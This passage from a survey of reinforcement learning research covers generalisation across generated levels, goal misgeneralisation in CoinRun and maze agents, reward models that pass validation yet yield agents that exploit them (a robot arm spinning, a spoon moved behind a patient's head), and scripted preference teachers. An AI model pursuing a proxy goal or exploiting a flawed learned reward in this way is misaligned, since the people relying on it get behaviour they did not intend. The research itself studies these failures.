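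Researchers can therefore train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others from the same generator. The most detailed figures come from an earlier study, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CoinRun. The table shows the percentage of CoinRun levels in which the agent reached the coin, averaged over five seeds. The smaller network is the one DQN used for Atari.

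| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 75.6 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

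With 100 training levels, the deeper network's success rate was 33 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was under 2 points with 4,000 levels and almost zero with 16,000. The smaller network still had a gap of 12 points at 4,000 levels. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In the same study's maze game, where the agent saw only the squares around it, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 levels and disappeared at 128,000.

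The Procgen study repeated the experiment in all 16 games, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the range of difficulty acts as a curriculum, where skills learned in some levels help the agent in others.

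A full set of these runs takes a lot of computing, so the recommended setup is to train on 500 levels and test on the game's full range. An easier setting uses 200 levels and needs about an eighth of the computing. The number 500 was chosen because it is near the point where agents begin to cope with new levels, which leaves room for a better method to show an improvement.

To find the bottom of each Procgen game's scale, the researchers also trained a policy with the screen masked. In CoinRun, this policy averages 5 out of a possible 10 points, so an agent can get a raw score of 5 without learning to use anything on the screen.

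### What Atari scores leave out

An Atari agent is trained and tested on the same game, with the same rooms or wall of bricks. ALE's creators proposed a split of games, but it tests whether an algorithm can learn further games from scratch. Sticky actions vary the timing of the agent's moves but not the layout of the game. Cobbe and colleagues call them a superficial remedy because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which describes a competition based on Procgen, makes the same criticism of ALE. The competition's organisers went beyond new levels and wrote four new games for the final evaluation.

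One Procgen experiment imitated the Atari arrangement. The agent always started on the same level, moved to the next one in a fixed order if it succeeded, and went back to the first if it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, though it rarely got past the twentieth. The training curve showed steady progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

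Procgen games are deterministic, so a program that replayed the actions from a successful CoinRun run would reach the coin every time on the same level. On a different level, those actions would probably make the character hit an obstacle, such as a saw. Testing on new levels therefore detects memorised action sequences, even though nothing random happens during play.

Randomness can still help. When Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the CoinRun agent's actions with random ones during training, its success on new levels rose more than with any of the standard methods against overfitting. But they tested this in only one game, and they cite earlier maze experiments in which sticky actions often failed to prevent memorisation.

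### The agent that ran past the coin

In every standard CoinRun level, the coin lies at the far right, so an agent can do perfectly on thousands of unseen levels without learning that the coin is the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped the chasms and dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

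The agent had trained on the true reward, which gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. This reward was correct in every level, so a badly learned reward did not cause the failure.

A success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent can get the coin by accident when its route to the right passes through it, as often happens. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often this happens by accident, got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small lead may only mean that it died less often. It kept moving to the right, past the coin, rather than seeking it out.

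PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and that showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to those predictions. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, although the critic predicted the most reward just in front of the wall. The same correct reward had produced a different wrong goal in each network, "move right" in the actor and "be at the wall" in the critic. A reward model is also a network that predicts reward from the screen, so it could plausibly make the same mistake as the critic.

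The same thing happened in two other modified Procgen games. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. In a version of Heist, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

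### How many unusual levels does an agent need?

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

Mazes seem to need a larger share of unusual training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three simple maze games in which they could set that share. In one, the cheese is usually in a corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. Their version of keys and chests also needed about 10% unusual levels. In the third game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough.

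They also prove why a small share may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the goal is in an unusual place in 1% of levels. An agent that always heads for the usual place, and fails completely in that 1%, has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent. The proof shows only that this is possible. Which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

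Their remedy is to find levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and train on those more often. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly wherever the cheese has moved, so it soon trains on those levels more. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the training levels were unusual, and some worked with fewer. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In keys and chests, one version that estimated this from the agent's own past scores did worse than ordinary training.

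The method also needs a trustworthy reward in the unusual levels, which a reward learner may not provide. Suppose people compare 5,500 pairs of CoinRun clips, and 2% of levels have a moved coin. If the clips come from random levels, about $1 - 0.98^2 \approx 4\%$ of the pairs, or 220, include such a level, and in many of those the coin won't be in view. In nearly all the other pairs, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would lead to the same answer. With 700 comparisons, at most about 28 pairs would be useful. If the reward model learns "reach the end", the agent's shortfall under that reward will look smallest in the levels where its behaviour is most wrong.

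### Reward models that pass their test and fail in use

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the reward model's version of this mistake as a form of causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) provide the most detailed evidence in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A script labelled 52,326 pairs of recordings by their true return. The researchers fitted a reward model to the labels, checked it on pairs from new recordings, and used it to train an agent.

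| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the learned reward gave the agent trained on it a return of 45.0 and the far more successful agent 3.4, so the reinforcement learning algorithm had optimised the learned reward and did not cause the failure. The first agent folded its arm and spun very fast. Faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward in the training recordings, and the agent moved faster than in any of them.

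In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. Count the distance in front of the mouth as positive, and suppose the true reward falls by one point per centimetre in either direction. A reward model can fit most of the data with a simpler rule, that a smaller signed number is better:

| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
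| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards agree in the recorded situations, but the agent learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. Langosco and colleagues changed the environment by moving the coin, whereas here the environment stayed the same and the agent reached unfamiliar situations by itself because the learned reward was highest there.

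The data had less variety than the number of labels suggests. The labels probably cover every possible pair of just 324 recordings, since $324 \times 323/2 = 52{,}326$. The researchers made these recordings by replacing an expert's actions with random ones at varying rates. Such a policy fails by being clumsy, so the data would rarely, if ever, show a robot skilfully doing the wrong thing.

Tien and colleagues then varied the set-up to see what made the problem worse. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, drastically improved results in Reacher but didn't help in feeding, where a relevant input caused the problem. Errors in the labels did a lot of damage that didn't show up in the accuracy test. With two of the four kinds of simulated error, the reward model was at least as accurate on new pairs as one trained on perfect labels, yet the agent trained with it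 did far worse. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy could produce a worse agent than one with 98.5%.

Hiding relevant information from the reward model also hurt performance. When the reward model could not observe the food, the agent trained on it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with equally limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the policy did not need to see the food.

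All these labels came from recordings made before the agent started training, so no later labels corrected the reward model's errors. The results are therefore most relevant to offline preference learning and to any reward model that researchers freeze and reuse.

### MAGICAL: one room for demonstrations, another for the test

Demonstrations can cause the same confusion, since a recording shows what someone did but not which parts of the scene mattered. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) measures this with eight tasks. A small robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace, for example to move one into the opposite corner, put them all in a line, or sort them by colour. People demonstrate each task from a single starting arrangement, and the test then changes one thing at a time, such as the colours, shapes or positions of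 the blocks. Episodes have a fixed length, so a learner cannot infer anything about the task from when they end.

Each method received ten demonstrations per task. Scores run from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect result, and the table shows their average over all tasks and five seeds.

| Test | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
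| Positions shifted by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New positions | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Testing only in the demonstration setting, as is usual, would have produced only the top row. Small shifts in position lowered scores only slightly on average, so most agents had done more than memorise a sequence of moves. In one task, though, the agent drove through nearly the same forward arc wherever it started. Scores were close to zero in nearly every task when the positions were completely new.

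Agents had more trouble with new colours than with new shapes, and sometimes froze or drove the wrong way when a block had an unfamiliar colour. Training the networks on slightly shifted, rotated and recoloured images raised both methods' scores in every row, but both still did badly with new positions. GAIL did worse when trained on all the tasks together, averaging 0.11 on new colours.

The table doesn't show what goal the agents learned. Behavioural cloning infers no reward, and GAIL's agent stops learning before the test, so both methods face the new arrangement with a fixed policy. A robot may freeze in front of a yellow block because it can no longer move sensibly, whatever its goal. To test a learned reward, researchers would have to use it to train a new agent in the new arrangement. The benchmark allows this, but these results don't include it.

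### Reward learning has made little use of Procgen

Procgen seems well suited to reward learning, but most studies that use it train on the game's own reward or copy an expert. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes Procgen as something imitation researchers could use "in principle", and says their field has no standard test of generalisation.

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022) trained imitation agents on recordings of a trained agent playing 100 levels of each game, tested them on 100 other levels, and ran the same methods on MAGICAL. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) includes behavioural cloning as a baseline in seven Procgen games. On new levels, cloning scored 5.31 in CoinRun, 4.03 in Maze and 2.1 in Heist. The original Procgen paper's blind policies, which can't see the screen, score about 5, 4 and 2 in these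 games at the hard setting, and 5, 5 and 3.5 at the easy one. The cloned agents therefore did little better than the blind policies, and possibly worse.

Fewer studies infer a reward in generated levels. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) adapts AIRL to two such environments. If experts demonstrate too few levels, the learned reward overfits to the particular routes they took. To avoid this, the method collects demonstrations only from a small fixed set of levels and learns the reward on that set before using it more widely.

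CoinRun is also useful for testing reward learning because a constant reward doesn't solve it, even though its episodes vary in length. With +1 per step, the best plan is to stay alive and avoid the coin until time runs out after 1,000 steps, because taking the coin ends the level. With −1 per step, the best plan is to end the episode quickly, usually by running into the nearest obstacle. An agent that reliably collects coins must therefore have learned something about coins or about the end of the level, and moving the coin shows which of the two it learned.

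### Driving in highway-env

Driving simulators change the traffic instead of the level. The most common in this research is highway-env, which Leurent released in 2018 as *An Environment for Autonomous Driving Decision-Making*. Farama's *Environments* lists ten highway-env tasks. In Highway, the agent drives fast on a multi-lane road without hitting other vehicles. In Merge, it joins the road from a slip road through dense traffic, and in Roundabout, it gets past vehicles entering and leaving. Metz and colleagues use driving tasks from this suite in their comparison of feedback types.

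In these three tasks, the agent doesn't steer but picks one of five actions: speed up, slow down, move one lane left, move one lane right, or do nothing. The observation is usually a short list of numbers. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), it has 20 numbers, which give the position and speed, both along and across the road, of the agent's car and the four closest vehicles ahead. A Procgen image has $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ numbers.

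Users can change the observations, actions, traffic and reward in a settings file, so a task's name doesn't fully define it. That study describes a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes both, plus a bonus for driving in the rightmost lane, and uses a faster version of Highway with three lanes, 20 other vehicles and 30-second episodes.

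### When the weights reverse a preference

A reward with all three terms can be written as

$$r_t = w_v\,s_t + w_l\,l_t - w_c\,c_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the car's speed on a scale from 0 to 1, $l_t$ is 1 in the rightmost lane, and $c_t$ is 1 if the car crashes. The weights $w_v$, $w_l$ and $w_c$ set how much each term matters.

Suppose a teacher compares two clips of ten steps each. In clip A, the car drives at top speed and crashes on the last step. In clip B, it follows a lorry at $s_t = 0.3$ and arrives safely. The car stays in the right lane in both clips, so the lane bonus cancels out. The other reward terms add up to $10w_v - w_c$ for A and $3w_v$ for B.

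| Speed weight | Collision weight | Return of A | Return of B | Chance of preferring A (Bradley-Terry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 10% |

The preference reverses when the collision weight is more than seven times the speed weight. With the first pair of weights, an error-free scripted teacher chooses the crash, although a person would almost certainly choose the lorry.

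Still, the first pair of weights isn't necessarily a bad reward. If a crash ends the episode, the fast car's total stays at 3.0, while the slow one collects $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 30 = 3.6$ over 30 steps. Under the same weights, A scores higher than B over the clip but lower over the episode, because the clip leaves out the reward A loses after the crash.

The two pairs can also be hard to tell apart until the traffic changes. Suppose driving fast for ten steps gains 2.8 points, as it does here, and leads to a crash with probability $p$. If we ignore later rewards, speeding is better when $2.8 > p\,w_c$. On a quiet road with $p = 0.1$, the expected crash penalty is 0.1 or 0.5 points, so speeding is better under both rewards. In traffic so dense that $p = 0.6$, the penalty is 0.6 or 3.0 points, so speeding is better only under the first reward. An agent that learned the wrong weights on the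 quiet road would pass every test there, much as the CoinRun agent did when the coin was in its usual place.

Preference studies on this kind of task have reported good results. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent on a three-lane road learned from preferences how to balance speed, safety and lane position. On several measures, it beat an agent trained directly on the task's reward. The study suggests that comparisons capture trade-offs better than absolute values do. But which agent drives better overall again depends on how much weight each goal deserves.

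### Learning a few weights instead of a picture

In the formula above, one comparison of A and B reveals whether $w_c$ is more or less than $7w_v$. This was the idea behind an earlier driving simulator. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers had written by hand, and used preferences to find the weights. If $\Phi(A)$ is the list of feature totals for clip A and $w$ the list of weights, a person who prefers A to B and makes no mistake has told the system that

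$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) > 0.$$

Each answer divides the possible weights into those consistent with it and those inconsistent with it. Because people make mistakes, the system keeps a probability distribution over the weights and lowers the probability of the inconsistent ones instead of discarding them.

Sadigh and colleagues also had the system write its own questions. For each one, it generated two new trajectories, with other cars moving around them, so that the answer would rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it could. Suppose we know only that the collision weight is between 0 and 64 times the speed weight. The best first question is one whose answer changes at 32, the next at 16 or 48, and six correct answers narrow the range to a width of 1. Questions that everyone would answer the same way, such as a safe fast car against a safe slow one, don't narrow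 it. In the driving simulator, this approach found the right weights faster than methods that didn't choose questions for how much they would narrow the range, or didn't generate new trajectories. When the researchers tried it with real people, the learned rewards were similar from person to person.

Working out each question takes time, so Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the system prepare several at once. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, added demonstrations because yes-or-no answers give little information about a reward with many dimensions.

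Learning three or four weights for hand-written features is far easier than learning a reward from pixels. A network given only the screen has to learn to recognise cars before it can learn that hitting one is bad, and it has only a few hundred or a few thousand labels for both tasks. Hand-written features already identify collisions, so only the weights have to be learned. A collision feature also means the same thing in light and heavy traffic, while a network may have learned to recognise collisions by something that accompanied them in training.

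The feeding robot's reward model received a short list of numbers instead of images, but it still learned the wrong rule because the network could combine them in any way that fitted the data. If the researchers had supplied the absolute distance to the mouth as a feature with a single weight, the learned reward could not have favoured both approaching from the front and overshooting behind the head. The itch-scratching task gives more direct evidence that a well-chosen input helps. More data, bigger networks and perfect labels all failed, but success rose sharply once Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a ready-made input for whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

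The drawback is that someone has to know in advance which features matter. If a passenger dislikes sharp braking and no feature measures it, the system can't learn that preference however many questions the passenger answers, and it may attribute the preference to speed or distance instead. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a statistical model that can fit curved relationships. More flexible models generally need more data, so these researchers, too, chose their questions actively.

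Even correct reward weights transfer to a new setting only if the features mean the same thing there. Speed and collisions matter on both motorways and roundabouts, but on a roundabout a bonus for the rightmost lane may reward a driver for missing the exit. Researchers can test transfer in highway-env by learning a reward on one road, freezing it, and training a new agent on another. They can also change the other drivers on the same road. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* replaced the simulator's rule-following cars with models of human driving and kept the reward unchanged. The same replacement would test a learned reward in traffic that the people who gave feedback never saw.

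## Can a scripted teacher stand in for a person?

Most of the preference experiments described so far used a scripted teacher instead of a person. In its simplest form, this program always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) added several human-like weaknesses to the teacher and used the modified versions to build a benchmark. Researchers were still using these weaknesses in 2026. Far fewer have checked whether people make the same errors, or whether they judge clips by total reward at all.

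### The B-Pref teacher, line by line

The program takes two segments of $H$ steps and does the following:

1. It adds up the true reward of each segment. If even the higher sum is below a threshold $\delta_\text{skip}$, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything like the task.
2. If the sums differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_\text{equal}$, it calls the segments equal.
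3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the formula below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses that preference, which imitates a slip of the hand.

The formula in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra settings:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(G^1 - G^2)\big)}, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^i_t.$$

The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the higher total. At zero it picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always picks the higher one. The memory setting $\gamma$ works like a discount factor applied backwards from the end of the clip. The last timestep counts in full and earlier ones count progressively less, as if the teacher remembered mainly how the clip ended. Steps 1 and 2 don't use $\gamma$, so the check for ties weights all timesteps equally.

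Rewards differ in size between tasks, so fixed thresholds would not work for all of them. Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to 10% of the current agent's average reward per segment. In a 1,000-step walking task with 50-step segments, an agent with an average return of 400 earns 20 per segment, so the threshold is 2. When its return reaches 900, the threshold rises to 4.5, so the teacher becomes more demanding as the agent improves.

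The benchmark has six teachers. The oracle makes no errors, and each of the others changes one setting. Two ten-step clips of a walking robot can illustrate the differences. In clip A, the robot earns 0.8 per step for five steps, then stumbles and earns 0.2 per step for the other five. In clip B, it earns 0.1 per step for five steps, then steadies itself and earns 0.7 per step for the other five. The total rewards are 5.0 for clip A and 4.0 for clip B. If the agent averages 4.5 per clip, the thresholds are 0.45.

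| Teacher | Setting changed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 73% |
| Short-memory ("Myopic") | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 90% |
| Skip | $\delta_\text{skip} = 0.45$ | A, because 5.0 is above the threshold |
| Equal | $\delta_\text{equal} = 0.45$ | A, because the gap of 1.0 is above the threshold |

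The short-memory teacher scores A at 2.75 and B at 3.11, so it always prefers the clip that ends well. The effect is stronger with 50-step segments, because the second half of the clip carries 93% of the weight.

The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the reward, so it differs between suites. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a 50-step segment can earn at most 50 points. If two segments differ by a tenth of that, or 5 points, the teacher errs about 0.7% of the time. In Meta-World, a 25-step segment can earn up to 250 points under the current rewards, so a tenth of the maximum is 25 points, and the teacher would practically never err on two segments that far apart.

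Lee and colleagues chose all these settings by hand and did not fit them to human answers. They accept that a single weakness may not match real behaviour, but point out that users can combine several.

### PEBBLE, PrefPPO and wrong labels

Lee and colleagues tested two methods with all six teachers on four tasks: walking with two legs (Walker) and with four (Quadruped) in the DeepMind suite, and Button Press and Sweep Into in Meta-World. They ran each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean. They scored the walking tasks by dividing the return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the Meta-World tasks by success rate.

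One method, PrefPPO, applies the 2017 approach of Christiano and colleagues using PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO learns only from recent play, which suits a changing reward but requires a lot of experience. The other, PEBBLE, which three of the B-Pref researchers had published earlier in 2021, uses SAC to learn from stored experience as well. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all stored experience so that none are out of date. Before it receives any feedback, the agent explores, with more reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. The teacher's first questions therefore show varied behaviour instead of random movements.

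PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tasks, with large gains in Meta-World. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration period and way of choosing questions, so PEBBLE's lead must come mainly from its use of stored experience.

Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose answers are always correct. Both often did poorly with the Mistake and stochastic teachers, which sometimes prefer the worse clip. (The paper's main text gives the Mistake teacher an error rate of 10%, but the appendix gives zero, which would make it another oracle.) Christiano and colleagues built an allowance for careless answers into their method, but it hardly helped when Lee and colleagues tried it on Walker with the Mistake teacher.

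On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle. An oracle has to choose even when two clips are nearly identical, and the reward model then learns to separate them. A teacher that can answer "equal" avoids this. Asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain produced more ties than asking about random pairs, but it also produced better agents, so ties were not a sign of wasted questions.

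The human contractors in the 2018 Atari study made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, so B-Pref's 10% error rate is at the upper end of that range. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites work that puts disagreement between human labellers at around 25%. If two labellers each err independently with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each. Some disagreement also comes from people wanting different things, in which case neither answer is an error.

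B-Pref's errors have become a standard way to make scripted teachers look more human. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* applies one of the five errors, chosen at random, to each label. This changes 16% or 28% of the labels, depending on the intensity. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

### Labels that fit the reward model's assumption

The standard reward model assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward, and B-Pref's teachers generate their answers from total reward. With $\beta = 1$, the stochastic teacher draws its answers from exactly the formula that the reward model then fits, though the poor results with this teacher show that the match doesn't make learning easy. The short-memory teacher departs from the formula only by weighting the steps unequally. If people answer by a different rule, no experiment with these teachers can reveal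 it, and methods that depend heavily on the assumption will look better than they should.

There is reason to think that people use a different rule. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how well the agent acted, given its situation. They measure this by regret, which here means the return lost by not acting optimally. Without discounting or randomness, the regret of a $k$-step segment is $V^*(s_0) - \big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\big)$, where $V^*$ is the return under optimal play. The preference formula stays the same, except that negative regret replaces the sum of rewards.

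Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret of the first clip is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$, and that of the second is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

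Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so a teacher that sums rewards ranks the first clip higher, even though the car is about to crash.

### What regret can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always contain enough information to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the original. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so a complete ranking of segments has every optimal action at the top. Any reward function that reproduces this ranking must therefore have the same optimal actions.

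Answers based on summed reward have no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 the other half. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases, an oracle that compares outcomes ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so its labels can't show which policy is right. A teacher that sometimes errs can convey more here, because its error rate depends on the size of the gap in reward.

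In random environments like this one, the regret model ranks behavior by the quality of the decision, regardless of the outcome. If the gamble is worth taking, the model ranks a lost gamble above the safe option. People may not always do the same. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

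Knox and colleagues tested the model on people by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare segments from a grid-based delivery game. The agent gains 50 points at its destination, loses 50 if it runs into a sheep, and loses a point or two per step depending on the road surface. Regret predicted the workers' preferences better than summed reward did, and rewards learned under the regret model led to policies that served the workers' aims better. However, the game has no randomness and is small enough for a computer to work out $V^*$ exactly. People can also see the best route at a glance, whereas they could not work out the best joint torques for a four-legged robot that way.

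Because of this result, some researchers simulate labels by regret. Hejna and colleagues did so for their Meta-World tasks, as described earlier. When Dong and colleagues' scripted teacher compares two actions in the same state, it uses the optimal advantage, which is the value of taking an action and then playing perfectly, minus the value of playing perfectly from the start. This is the negative of one step's regret. It makes sense for comparing single actions because an action's immediate reward leaves out most of its consequences.

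A regret-based teacher can also favour methods that share its assumption. CPL, the method of Hejna and colleagues, assumes that people answer by regret, while its rival P-IQL assumes they answer by summed reward. The teacher in their comparison answered by regret, so part of CPL's lead may come from the labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines how this mismatch affects a reward model. When people answer by regret but the software assumes summed reward, the values that best fit their answers are optimal advantages, which are zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent then trains on these values as if they were rewards.

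*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reduces the problem by comparing whole episodes. If two episodes start in the same state and both run to the end, nothing is left out of the sum, and in an environment without randomness the two models predict the same answer. But a person then has to watch entire episodes, and each answer gives less information about which step was good.

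Regret also depends on what the agent could do next, and people may disagree about that. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect preferences, and that simple interventions can change these beliefs. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it stay well away from a ledge, even if an expert could safely walk along it. A regret-based script normally assumes that the agent will act optimally, but in the paper's simulations, labellers who made that assumption often produced worse results than labellers with other beliefs.

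### Errors that depend on the clips

B-Pref's Mistake teacher is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a difficult one, which is presumably not true of people. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built scripted teachers whose errors depend on the clips. One errs more when the two clips are similar. Another errs on pairs that differ greatly in joint torque, because violent movements make a clip look unstable. A third errs when the current reward model gives the two clips nearly equal returns. Hybrid teachers combine these rules.

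Li and colleagues tested the teachers with RIME, a method designed to cope with wrong labels. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, trusts the labels that agree with it, and reverses those that strongly contradict it. The table shows average returns over five runs for two of the tasks, with 10% and 40% of the labels wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% |
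|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 |
| Large difference in torque | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 |
| Close according to the reward model | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 |
| Similar and close according to the reward model | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 |

The differences at 10% are mostly within the variation between runs. At 40%, HalfCheetah agents still learned something when the errors were spread evenly, but learned nothing when the errors fell on pairs that the reward model scored about equally. RIME cannot detect errors on these pairs, because a wrong answer doesn't contradict near-equal scores. In Walker, errors on similar clips did less harm than errors spread evenly. Similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so confusing them has little effect.

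The most damaging scripted teachers are also the least like people, since a human labeller cannot know which pairs of clips the reward model scores almost equally. They work better as a stress test. Mislabelling similar clips is a more plausible human error, and the evidence on it is mixed.

Li and colleagues also report that methods with no protection against wrong labels, including PEBBLE, often beat RIME. RIME failed to come first in 94% of comparisons in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped. With four methods in the comparison, one no better than the others would fail to come first about 75% of the time. RIME did better than that in Walker and Quadruped, so only the HalfCheetah result counts strongly against it.

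The clearest evidence that a teacher's error rate alone does not predict how well an agent learns comes from Li and colleagues, who had models from the Qwen 2.5 VL family, which interpret images, judge pictures of CartPole. The smallest model got 45.8% of its answers wrong, barely better than chance. The agent trained on those answers still achieved a return of −201, against −2,237 for an agent whose labels had the same share of errors spread at random. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical pictures, so it usually gave the right answer when the answer mattered. A larger model that was wrong only 7% of the time showed no such benefit. Its agent got −158, against −22 for the agent with random errors, although this comparison rests on a single run.

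No people took part in these experiments, and Li and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out how often non-experts make these kinds of errors.

### People and scripts on the same tasks

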